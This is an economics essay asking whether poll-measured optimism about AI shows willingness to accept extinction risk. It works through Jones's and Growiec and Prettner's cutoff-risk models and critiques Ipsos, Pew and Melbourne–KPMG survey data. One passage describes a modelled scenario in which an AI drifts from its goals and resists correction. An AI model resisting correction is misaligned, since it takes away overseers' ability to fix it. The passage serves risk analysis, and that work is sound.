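# Does general optimism about AI imply acceptance of catastrophe risk?

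## The tradeoff that economic models ask about

Opinion polls about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly record general attitudes, such as whether AI excites people or makes them nervous, whether they expect it to help or harm them, and whether they think it has more benefits than drawbacks. Economists who study advanced AI consider the possibility that it could make people several times richer but could also kill everyone, and they want to know how large a risk of extinction people would accept for that wealth. This is the cutoff risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or society would still choose to go ahead with AI for a stated benefit. Someone whose cutoff is 2% would accept the benefit at a 1% risk but refuse it at 3%.

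In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) calls this choice "the Oppenheimer Question", after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Suppose AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a small, one-time chance that it would kill everyone. Would you develop it, and how much risk would you accept: 1%, or 10%?

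### Belief and willingness

A person who says she is optimistic about AI may mean that she expects large benefits, that she thinks harms are unlikely or mild (low perceived risk), or that she would accept a stated probability of harm in return for a stated benefit (risk acceptance). Expectations about benefits and harms are beliefs that evidence can show to be wrong, while risk acceptance is a preference. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore still differ in how much risk they would accept.

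The polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Two people could both say yes even though one would accept at least 200 times as much extinction risk as the other. The first might think the chance that AI causes human extinction is one in 100,000, and want AI development stopped if she came to believe it was one in 1,000. The second might put the chance at 10% and want development to continue at anything up to 20%.

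A favourable answer gives some information about a respondent's cutoff if we make the generous assumption that she had catastrophe in mind and weighed it against the gains. Her answer then implies that her cutoff is above the risk she perceives. If a pollster knows that she expects a 5% chance of catastrophe and still wants to go ahead, the pollster can infer that her cutoff is at least 5%, and possibly much more. For a respondent who thinks extinction is impossible, the minimum is zero, and her optimism is consistent with any cutoff.

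### What a year of life is worth

To compare extra income with a chance of extinction, an economist needs an exchange rate between money and survival. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, bases this rate on the value of a statistical life. Economists infer that value from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or what employers must pay them to accept a slightly higher one. If 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American policymakers use a figure of about that size, as Jones notes in the 2025 paper on which his slides are based.

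Jones applies the $10 million to a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, which makes a year of life worth around $250,000. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

The formal version uses utility, u(c), a number for how well off a person is at a level of consumption c, with death set at zero. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Dividing the utility of a year alive by u′(c) converts it into money, and dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption:

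v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

In Jones's calibration v is about 6 today.

That 6 is based on evidence from small risks, but the model applies it to large ones. Jones calculates in the slides that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Few people have ever faced a bill that large to avoid a risk, so nobody has observed whether they would pay it.

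### Letting the AI run

Jones begins with a deliberately bare model. Society can switch on an advanced AI and leave it running for T years. Each year of running raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still there is e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors then enjoy the constant consumption c for ever. Expected welfare is

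e^(−δT) · N · u(c) / ρ

where N is the number of people and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Both N and ρ scale the total up or down without affecting the best choice of T, so they drop out.

Now let the AI run a little longer. The cost is a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of being alive. The gain is extra consumption of g · c, and each unit of it is worth u′(c). Running the AI longer pays as long as δ · u(c) is smaller than g · c · u′(c). Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) turns this into a comparison of δ · v(c) with g, and the planner should switch the machine off when

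v(c) = g / δ

The right-hand side is a benefit-cost ratio, the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, it is 10. Today a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so the AI should run until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and usually write it as γ. Jones uses a standard function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ equals 1. He measures consumption in units of today's level, so c₀ = 1, and sets the constant ū so that v equals 6 today.

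In the logarithmic case v(c) = ū + log c, so ū is 6. For v to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per head has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year, 55-fold growth takes 40 years. With a 1% annual risk, the probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts roughly a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

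With γ = 2, the formula is v(c) = ūc − 1, which makes ū equal to 7. Then v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a gain of 57%. This takes four and a half years at 10% growth, and the accumulated risk is 4.4%. The calculations for log utility and γ = 2 both agree with Jones's table. For log utility, the table has a factor of 54.60, 40.0 years and a risk of 0.33. For γ = 2, it has a factor of 1.57, 4.5 years and a risk of 0.04. At γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

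The collapse between γ = 1 and γ = 2 occurs because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7 however much people consume, and people today are already at 6. Log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, and each doubling of income adds as much utility as the one before.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, below today's v of 6, and the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The turning point is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones describes his two values for δ as "completely made up", and this sensitivity is one of the paper's main results. The log-utility planner accepts a 33% risk of extinction when the annual risk is 1% and none when it is 2%, so the one-in-three figure reflects the assumed annual risk as well as her preferences.

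### The one-time gamble

One in three is the total risk a planner accumulates when she can stop at any moment. If a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble were the only way to get the same gain, the highest risk worth accepting would be larger. On Jones's numbers for log utility, life today has a utility of 6 and life at 55 times today's consumption has a utility of 10, so someone offered that gamble should accept any risk up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

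Jones's second model has this take-it-or-leave-it form, with a more realistic alternative. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people face a 1% annual chance of dying, which amounts to a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is 10%, and a single extinction risk δ applies at the moment of adoption. The planner goes ahead if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The cutoff, δ*, is the risk at which she is indifferent:

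δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

Here δ is a one-time probability, whereas in the first model it was a probability per year. A reader who carries a 1% figure from one model to the other will be off by a factor of up to 40.

When γ = 2, the cutoff can be calculated by hand. Jones sets the effective discount rate at 1% a year, and the 1% mortality rate raises the total to 2%. If everybody had unlimited consumption from today, welfare per person would be 7/0.02 = 350. Growth of 2% falls short of that by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 and gives 325. Growth of 10% falls short by 1/(0.02 + 0.10), about 8, and gives 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. It is low because growth of 2% already delivers 93% of the welfare that unlimited consumption would bring, so faster growth can add little to justify the risk.

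Jones also considers a "singularity", an immediate jump to infinite consumption, and a further possibility in which AI halves the mortality rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The cutoffs he reports are these:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Singularity | Singularity, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
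| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

Longer lives raise the cutoff far more than greater consumption does. At γ = 3, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises it from 1.9% to 2.6%, while halving mortality raises it from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that a lower death rate and extinction risk are "in the same units". For an individual, cancer and AI are both possible causes of death, so a treatment that removes much of the first risk can offset a good deal of the second. The utility from extra consumption has a ceiling, while the utility from extra years of life grows almost in proportion to the years.

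Patience increases the risk worth taking for longer lives but reduces the risk worth taking for money. When Jones lowers the discount rate so that future generations count for more, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for mortality, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches similarly high tolerances while counting only the interests of people who already exist. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality, and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Both results depend on a large assumption about AI's benefits, that it will actually extend lives.

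Summaries of these cutoffs tend to round them. In Jones's slides, for example, the cutoff falls to "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, but *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024, *American Economic Review: Insights*) gives 4.9% for γ = 2.

### Whose curvature, and whose life

People differ in γ, and even those with the same γ can differ in v. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble than richer ones because extra consumption is worth more to them. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, he extends the point to countries, saying that poor nations may tolerate more AI risk than the United States. He adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take such gambles than the average person. He cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

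By Jones's logic, low incomes alone could produce a high cutoff in a poor country, even without special enthusiasm for technology. An analyst who found both optimism and risk acceptance in such a country would still have to show that the two were connected.

The model also equates the certain death of 10% of the population with a 10% chance that everyone dies, because it adds up individual utilities and each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the second is worse, and that taking their view seriously could lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. A respondent who refuses a gamble because she would prefer to wait ten years may still have a high cutoff if the choice were now or never.

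### When the planner says no

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner take the approach further, and their planner sometimes prefers that nobody develop "transformative" AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people and could replace all human labour. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They assume that growth would stay at 1.75% a year unless such an AI took over society's main decisions. If it did, growth might reach 20% or 30% a year provided its goals suited human beings; otherwise, everyone would die at once.

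If growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%, their planner tolerates a 45% risk of immediate extinction with log utility. With a curvature of 1.5, close to what they regard as realistic, she tolerates 0.28%. (Their text has 0.0028%, evidently a mistake for the probability of 0.0028 in their table.) With a curvature of 2, she tolerates about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 was thousands of times higher, even though he assumed slower growth. Most of the difference comes from how the two models value being alive. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption falls to bare subsistence and make no further adjustment. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is roughly 47,000 times that minimum, a value that reproduces their results for log utility, γ = 1.5 and γ =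 2. At γ = 2, it makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $1.9 billion at American consumption levels, far more than people's behaviour towards small risks suggests. Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoffs are therefore poor evidence of what actual people would tolerate. The direction of their result is better supported, since Jones also finds that the cutoff falls steeply once γ passes 1.

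In some of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the danger comes later. In one, extinction is certain but its date varies. Again at 30% growth and 3% discounting, the planner with log utility accepts the AI if extinction is at least 42 years away, while the planner with a curvature of 1.5 requires at least 196 years. In another scenario, an AI that starts out with good goals may later drift away from them and resist correction. Here they fix the risk of immediate extinction at 0.003% and ask how much additional risk of doom after 50 years the planner would accept. With a curvature of 2, she refuses the technology at every growth rate and discount rate they try, because the 0.003% risk alone exceeds what she can tolerate.

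Patience can make a planner more or less willing to accept the threat of extinction. If extinction would come at once or never, a more patient planner with log utility accepts more risk, because she gives more weight to the rich future that follows a success. If extinction is certain to come at a later date, she requires that date to be further off, because the years after it matter more to her.

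Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the weakest part of their model, which Jones's shares, is its measure of curvature. Economists estimate curvature largely from how people spread their spending over time and handle financial risk. Nobody knows whether the same number describes people's willingness to risk human extinction, and Growiec and Prettner ask readers to treat their results "with due caution". If the number doesn't carry over, economists are choosing between γ = 1 and γ = 2 using evidence about a different kind of decision. That choice moves Jones's cutoff from about 35% to about 5%. Researchers could instead ask people directly what extinction risk they would accept.

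### What a survey question would have to state

Very few surveys come close to asking for a cutoff for acceptable risk. One is a 2025 Australian survey in which people weighed delay and longer lives against catastrophe. The models show fairly precisely what respondents would need to know for their answers to yield a cutoff.

A survey question would need to specify the size and kind of the benefit. If it mentions only "great benefits", one respondent may think of a higher salary and another of a cure for cancer, and at γ = 3 those benefits justify risks of around 2% and around 26%. The question would also need to specify what happens without AI. Jones's gamble compares 10% growth with 2% growth, but a respondent who expects stagnation or decline without AI has more to gain from the same offer.

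Researchers have to state the probability of catastrophe as a number, and one number is not quite enough. A person who accepts a 1% risk has shown only that her cutoff, the highest risk she would accept, is at least 1%. Researchers can raise the figure step by step until she refuses, or they can give different figures to randomly chosen groups and compare how many people in each group accept. The second method measures how cutoffs vary across a population but doesn't identify any one person's cutoff.

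"Catastrophe" can mean anything from a financial crash to the death of every human being. In the models it means extinction, so a cutoff for an accident that kills thousands can't be used as a cutoff for extinction. A cutoff for the death of a tenth of humanity can't be used either, unless respondents share the indifference that Jones assumes for his planner.

The probability needs a time span. A one-time 1% risk of extinction is small by the standards of these models, but a 1% risk every year for 40 years adds up to a one-in-three chance. Respondents who hear "a 1% risk" with no period may have either in mind. The benefit also needs a date, because a 70-year-old has less use for growth that arrives in 2060 than a 20-year-old does.

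The question of who bears the risk is the easiest to overlook. In Jones's model, everyone faces the same risk and shares the gain. A survey question can involve a risk to the respondent's own life, to her country, or to all of humanity, including people not yet born, and there is reason to expect the answers to differ. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction, since humanity survives any one person's death. They add that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take this kind of risk. Respondents who would accept a risk for themselves may still object to a company making that choice for them.

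## The Ipsos AI Monitor: more benefits than drawbacks

The Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey of attitudes to AI in about thirty countries, leaves nearly all of these details open. Respondents say whether they agree with a series of statements. The broadest is "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Two others begin the same way but end with "make me excited" or "make me nervous".

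The fifth edition, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), came out on 2 June and covers 32 countries. For the previous edition, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. That is about 770 people per country on average. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so small gaps between countries mean little.

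But Ipsos recruits mainly from online panels rather than at random, and in poorer countries the people on these panels tend to be more urban, better educated and better off than the rest of the population. Stanford HAI describes the same problem in another online survey, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The people missing from these samples may also know less about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 28% of adults in 18 middle-income countries had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 9% in 18 high-income countries. Online panels will include few such people, so Ipsos's results for poorer countries describe the better-connected part of the public.

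### Excited and nervous at once

On average across the 32 countries, 51% of people say that AI products excite them and 50% say that the products make them nervous. Ipsos adds that "increasingly" the same people feel both. The two averages alone can't establish this, because they are also consistent with an overlap of only 1% of the population. The regional averages in Ipsos (2026) are more informative. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

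| Region | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous | Smallest possible share feeling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | +12 | 16% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | +9 | 3% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | −11 | 0% |
| North America | 29% | 65% | −36 | 0% |

In the Asia-Pacific region the two figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents there agreed with both statements, and the true share could be much larger. People in that region are 25 percentage points more excited than Europeans but also slightly more nervous, so high excitement does not indicate low worry in this comparison. Stanford HAI also found in the 2025 data that excitement and nervousness "do not align closely" across countries.

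The polling company Gallup found a similar mixture when it interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that an average of 72% said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% said they felt worried, sad or angry. Those figures also add up to more than 100% (113%), so at least 13% must have named feelings of both kinds.

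Some people also judge AI favourably while expecting it to do a specific, serious harm. In South Korea, 67% tell Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that around seven in ten South Koreans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Unless the two samples differ a great deal, more than a third of South Koreans must hold both views. These people have more than a general liking for technology, because they expect a real harm and think the benefits outweigh it. But that harm is job loss, and their answers don't show how they would respond to a risk to everyone's life.

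### What agreement implies about a cutoff

Even if we assume that a respondent who agrees with Ipsos's statement has taken catastrophe into account, her agreement shows only that her cutoff risk is higher than the risk she thinks there is. Four hypothetical respondents show how little a pollster can learn from this.

| Respondent | Risk she believes in | Risk she would accept | Agrees with Ipsos's statement? | What a pollster who knew her belief could infer about her cutoff |
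|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.1% | Yes | At least 0% |
| B | 5% | 20% | Yes | At least 5% |
| C | Has not considered it | Unknown | Yes | Nothing |
| D | 30% | 20% | No | Below 30% |

A, B and C count as optimists in Ipsos's results, and D counts as a sceptic. Yet D would accept 200 times as much risk as A. If a trustworthy expert told both women that the true risk was 1%, A would want AI development stopped and D would want it to continue. A agrees with the statement only because she believes nothing terrible can happen.

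B and D would both accept a risk of up to 20%, but they give opposite answers because B thinks the actual risk is lower than that and D thinks it is higher. Their disagreement is about facts, so new evidence could resolve it without changing how much risk either would accept.

A pollster can also learn something from D's answer. If she weighed catastrophe against the benefits and rejected AI, her cutoff must be below the 30% risk she believes in. But this inference holds only if catastrophe was her reason. Someone who disagrees with the statement because she dislikes chatbots or fears for her job could have any cutoff. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that 38% of Britons agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, 56% expect AI to make the job market worse over the next three to five years, and only 37% trust companies using AI to protect their personal data. A Briton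 worried about jobs or data could reject the statement without having thought about extinction.

A pollster could learn more by asking respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is. Suppose 20% of a sample put the risk at 5% or higher and also say AI has more benefits than drawbacks. On the generous reading, at least 20% of the sample would have a cutoff of 5% or more. The other optimists might have equally high cutoffs or might be like A, so the pollster still couldn't estimate the average. The Monitor doesn't allow even this calculation. Stanford HAI charts eleven statements that Ipsos has put to respondents over the years, on subjects such as personal data, bias and changes to daily life, and none of them mentions loss of control or extinction.

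Even if respondents weighed all of AI's benefits and harms, their answers would not show whether they want more AI. A person can think that today's AI products do more good than harm and still want companies to stop building more powerful systems. The economic models are about whether to develop AI further.

### Phone apps and the future of humanity

Respondent C, who is thinking only of the apps on her phone, may be the most typical of the four, since "products and services" makes people think of things they already use. The benefits they know best are modest. In the 2026 survey, 62% of workers say AI has saved them time at work in the past year. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, 56% of respondents expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, but they were less sure that it would help their country's economy or job market. Someone who thinks that saving an hour a week outweighs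 the occasional wrong answer is weighing much smaller benefits and risks than Jones's planner, who stands to gain growth of 10% a year or a doubled lifespan.

On average, 63% of Ipsos respondents admit to using AI tools that they don't fully trust. This is closer to risk acceptance than excitement is, because these people see a possible harm and go ahead anyway. But they can also limit the harm. In Britain, where half of respondents use such tools, 74% say they don't trust AI's output enough to use it without checking. Someone who finds a mistake in a chatbot's answer can correct it and try again, which would be impossible if the mistake had killed everyone.

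Other researchers have moved the question away from products. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, a 2025 American study, asked respondents to rate the "further development" of AI on a seven-point scale, from the risks definitely outweighing the benefits to the benefits definitely outweighing the risks. It also asked how strongly they opposed or supported that development. These questions improve on Ipsos's wording by directing attention to what companies may build next and by separating a person's judgment of the consequences from what she wants to happen. They still don't quantify the risks or benefits, so A and B could both choose the highest point on the scale.

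The World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, includes a broader question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of the 33,803 who gave a favourable or unfavourable answer, 57% were favourable. They then trained a statistical model to predict those answers from hundreds of other survey responses. The strongest predictor was general optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in all 24 countries.

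The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and a predictor is not necessarily a cause. But the result suggests that people's overall verdicts on AI rest partly on a broader belief that science makes the world better. This belief could raise the benefits a person expects from AI, lower the risk she perceives, or both. None of these changes would require her to accept a higher probability of disaster for a given gain.

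### Weighing AI against the environment

In 2026 Ipsos asked specifically about environmental costs, and on average 49% of respondents agreed that "the potential benefits of AI for society outweigh the environmental costs". Ipsos summarises this as people seeing AI's benefits as greater than its environmental cost, although 49% is just short of a majority. Disagreement is 39% in Ipsos's web summary but 37% in the full report's chart. Agreement ranges from 26% to 77% across countries, and disagreement is more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. In Britain, 49% disagree.

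This statement is a better guide to people's priorities than the one about products. A respondent has to weigh the benefits against a drawback that Ipsos chose, so she can't answer by thinking only about whether her phone's assistant is useful. The statement also covers "potential" benefits "for society", so she can include medical discoveries or economic growth that haven't happened yet.

She still has to guess how much environmental damage AI causes. One person may believe that AI uses 1% of her country's electricity and would object if it used 2%. Another may believe that it uses 10% and would tolerate 30%. Both can agree with the statement, for the same reason that A and B can both call AI beneficial. Their agreement implies only that each would tolerate more environmental damage than she thinks AI causes.

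Ipsos could solve this by asking a tradeoff question with stated amounts, such as whether people would accept a 3% rise in their country's carbon emissions in return for a 5% rise in its income.

Even then, nobody could convert the result into a maximum acceptable chance of extinction. AI's electricity use already does damage, which governments can reduce later by building cleaner power stations. Extinction may never happen, but it would be irreversible. A person might accept higher emissions because she expects engineers to deal with them eventually, but refuse even a very small chance of extinction because nobody would be left to recover from it. Someone else might object to data centres near her home but accept a large risk for a chance at a cure for ageing.

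### Ranking countries by optimism

Economists might not need an exact cutoff for each country if they could learn which countries have higher ones. The net-benefit question could reasonably be used for this if people everywhere saw the same risks in AI and expected the same benefits. Differences in agreement would then have to come from differences in the risk people accept, and a country with more agreement would have more people whose cutoff was above the shared estimate of the risk. Ipsos could therefore rank countries by risk tolerance without asking anyone about probabilities.

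Surveys with different wording and methods also rank countries in a broadly similar way. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that Gallup found optimism outweighing concern across the 37 countries, with high levels of worry in Western countries. More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam told Gallup that AI would mostly make daily life better, while only 36% in the United States saw it as mostly helpful. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a survey by the research firm Public First, which asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigeria had the most favourable balance of opinion, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, and the United States and Canada had the least favourable. A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), cites another international survey in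 which people in Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Singapore were much more likely to see large benefits than people in Australia, Britain or the United States.

Pew's results fit the pattern less well, since a median of only 14% of people in high-income countries and 13% in middle-income ones are more excited than concerned. Ipsos asks people whether they are excited but doesn't ask them to weigh that against worry, so its excitement figures can be high even where few people would say they are more excited than worried.

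Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which could also distort the ranking. *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, a study of 236,089 people in 30 countries, builds on earlier evidence that this tendency varies with culture and may bias international comparisons. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) makes the broader point that two countries' average scores can differ simply because people there use the answer scale differently.

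A person who agrees with everything will say that AI makes them both excited and nervous, so subtracting Ipsos's figures for nervousness from those for excitement is a rough way to remove much of the effect. The regions stay in the same order, with Asia-Pacific first, then Latin America, Europe and North America. A habit of agreeing therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern, though it may partly explain why Asia-Pacific has slightly more nervousness than Europe. The same check isn't possible for the benefits statement, because it has no opposite, such as "more drawbacks than benefits". Translation may also affect the answers. Flanders and Nungsari warn that a shared codebook doesn't guarantee that the World Values Survey's question means the same thing in every language, and the same could be true of "drawbacks" in the Ipsos survey.

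All this makes the ranking fairly good evidence about who is optimistic. To use it as a ranking of cutoffs, an economist would also have to show that people in different countries see similar risks and expect similar benefits. Pew's results make that hard to believe. A median of 55% in high-income countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. Medians of 35% and 22%, respectively, expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. People in poorer countries seem less likely to expect the kinds of harm Pew asked about, though neither of these harms is extinction.

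Different beliefs about the risk can even reverse the ranking of countries. In one hypothetical country, everyone would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe and believes the actual risk is 0.5%, so everyone says that AI is worth it. In a second country, half the people would accept a 1% risk and the other half 10%, but everyone believes the actual risk is 5%, so only half say that AI is worth it. Ipsos would rank the first country far above the second, even though everyone in the second would accept at least as much risk as people in the first, and half would accept ten times as much.

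Changes over time are ambiguous in the same way. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They may have become less willing to take risks, but they may also now see more danger or expect less benefit. Ipsos suggests that enthusiasm may have fallen in Britain because AI is not living up to the hype. If so, Britons now expect less from AI, but they may still accept as much risk as before for the same benefit.

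Many of the optimistic countries are poorer than the pessimistic ones, which fits Jones's argument that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. But if people in poorer countries also expect less harm, their beliefs alone could produce the same pattern. Singapore is rich and still among the most optimistic countries in Stanford HAI's account, so poverty can't explain its optimism. An unusually high 81% of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans. People who expect regulators to prevent a disaster have good reason to think one is unlikely, so they can welcome AI without being willing to accept much risk.

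## Pew, Melbourne–KPMG and the World Risk Poll: concern, trust and expected harm

Ipsos asks mainly about products people already use, and its online panels miss many of the less connected people in poorer countries. Three other large surveys use different questions, and two of them also reach people offline. Pew Research Center asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ask whether people trust AI and accept its use. Gallup, which runs the World Risk Poll for a British safety charity, asks whether AI will help or harm people in the respondent's country.

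### Concern and excitement

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys of adults in 25 countries. Between January and April 2025, Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States by telephone in 13 high-income countries, face to face in ten others, nearly all of them poorer, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia. In the United States, 5,023 members of Pew's own randomly recruited panel answered the question in June.

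Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel "more concerned than excited", "more excited than concerned" or "equally concerned and excited". Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was the most common in none. Israel had the largest share of people who were more excited, at 29%.

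The 42% who are equally concerned and excited have compared the strength of two feelings, without having to choose anything. Their answer therefore doesn't show that they are close to their cutoff, the point at which Jones's planner is indifferent. Two people may both feel as much dread as excitement about emigrating, yet one may leave while the other stays.

The answer also doesn't show how strong the feelings are. A man who is mildly interested in chatbots and mildly uneasy about them would count as equally concerned and excited, and so would a woman who thinks AI will either cure her illness or kill everyone. A tradeoff question, such as how much economic growth they would give up for safer AI, would require a sacrifice from each of them. None of Pew's three options does. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited, but some of them may still want AI companies to continue their work.

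South Koreans' overall judgment of AI products is more favorable than their feelings about AI might suggest. In Pew's survey, 22% said they were more excited than concerned about AI, and 61% said they were equally excited and concerned. Yet 67% told Ipsos that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. If the two samples are comparable, at least 45% of South Koreans hold that favorable view without being more excited than concerned.

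A low share of concerned respondents can also mean that many people gave no answer. In India only 19% were more concerned than excited, the second-lowest share after South Korea's 16%. But the three answers add up to 74% in India and 99% in South Korea, so about a quarter of Indians chose none of them. Among Indians who chose one, 26% were more concerned than excited. Poushter and colleagues also report that fewer than half of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI.

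Trust in regulation may help explain why some people are enthusiastic about AI. In 19 countries, Pew found that people who were mainly excited were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. In Greece, 51% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 16% of the concerned group. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Singapore's optimism, that people who trust regulators see less danger. But enthusiasm could also lead people to trust regulators, or both attitudes could come from a general trust in institutions. Supporters of the governing party, for example, were also more trusting in most of the countries.

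### What it means to "accept" AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 72% of people accept the use of AI, which sounds much closer to risk acceptance. The Melbourne researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They invited research panel members to respond online, so their samples probably have much the same gaps as those of Ipsos.

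Many of the people who accept AI don't trust it. Across all countries, 54% are wary of trusting AI systems, a group that includes people who are unsure. Since 72% and 54% add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must be both accepting and wary. The same calculation works within richer and poorer countries:

| | Trust AI | Accept its use | Smallest possible share who accept it without trusting it |
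|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| Emerging economies | 57% | 84% | 27% |

Acceptance is a less demanding standard than trust. People in emerging economies are far more trusting and more accepting of AI than people in advanced economies, but the gap between trust and acceptance is almost the same in both groups.

Acceptance in this study means accepting the use of AI, so it also differs from the risk acceptance that economists want to measure. Gillespie and colleagues describe trust as central to "sustained acceptance and adoption", which groups acceptance with the decision to take up a new technology. Jones's planner, by contrast, accepts a known probability of disaster in exchange for a known gain, and she could refuse.

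People can accept the use of AI for reasons that have little to do with risk. One person may think it is perfectly safe and so see no risk to accept. Another may dislike it but see no way of avoiding it. Half of the employees in the study feel they will be left behind if they don't use AI, and someone under that pressure may put up with a technology she would have voted to stop. A person may also accept AI on the understanding that governments will control it. About 70% of respondents believe regulation is necessary, so at least 42% must both accept AI and want it regulated. Yet only 43% think current laws are adequate. If people who accept AI but want it regulated learned that no further regulation was coming, some might withdraw their acceptance.

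In the study, Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and opinion in advanced economies is divided. The concerns they call widespread are cybersecurity, privacy and intellectual property, misinformation, loss of human connection, job loss and deskilling. These harms are serious, but none is extinction, so we can learn no more about a person's cutoff from this question than from Ipsos's.

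Respondents' behaviour at work is limited evidence of whether they would accept a risk of catastrophe, because people who are careless with company data may be extremely cautious about their own lives. Two in three employees say they rely on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half say they have made mistakes in their work because of AI. Almost half admit to breaking their employer's rules on AI and to uploading sensitive company information to public tools. But much of the harm from these mistakes falls on employers and customers, while the employee saves time. In Jones's model, everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

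### Mostly help or mostly harm

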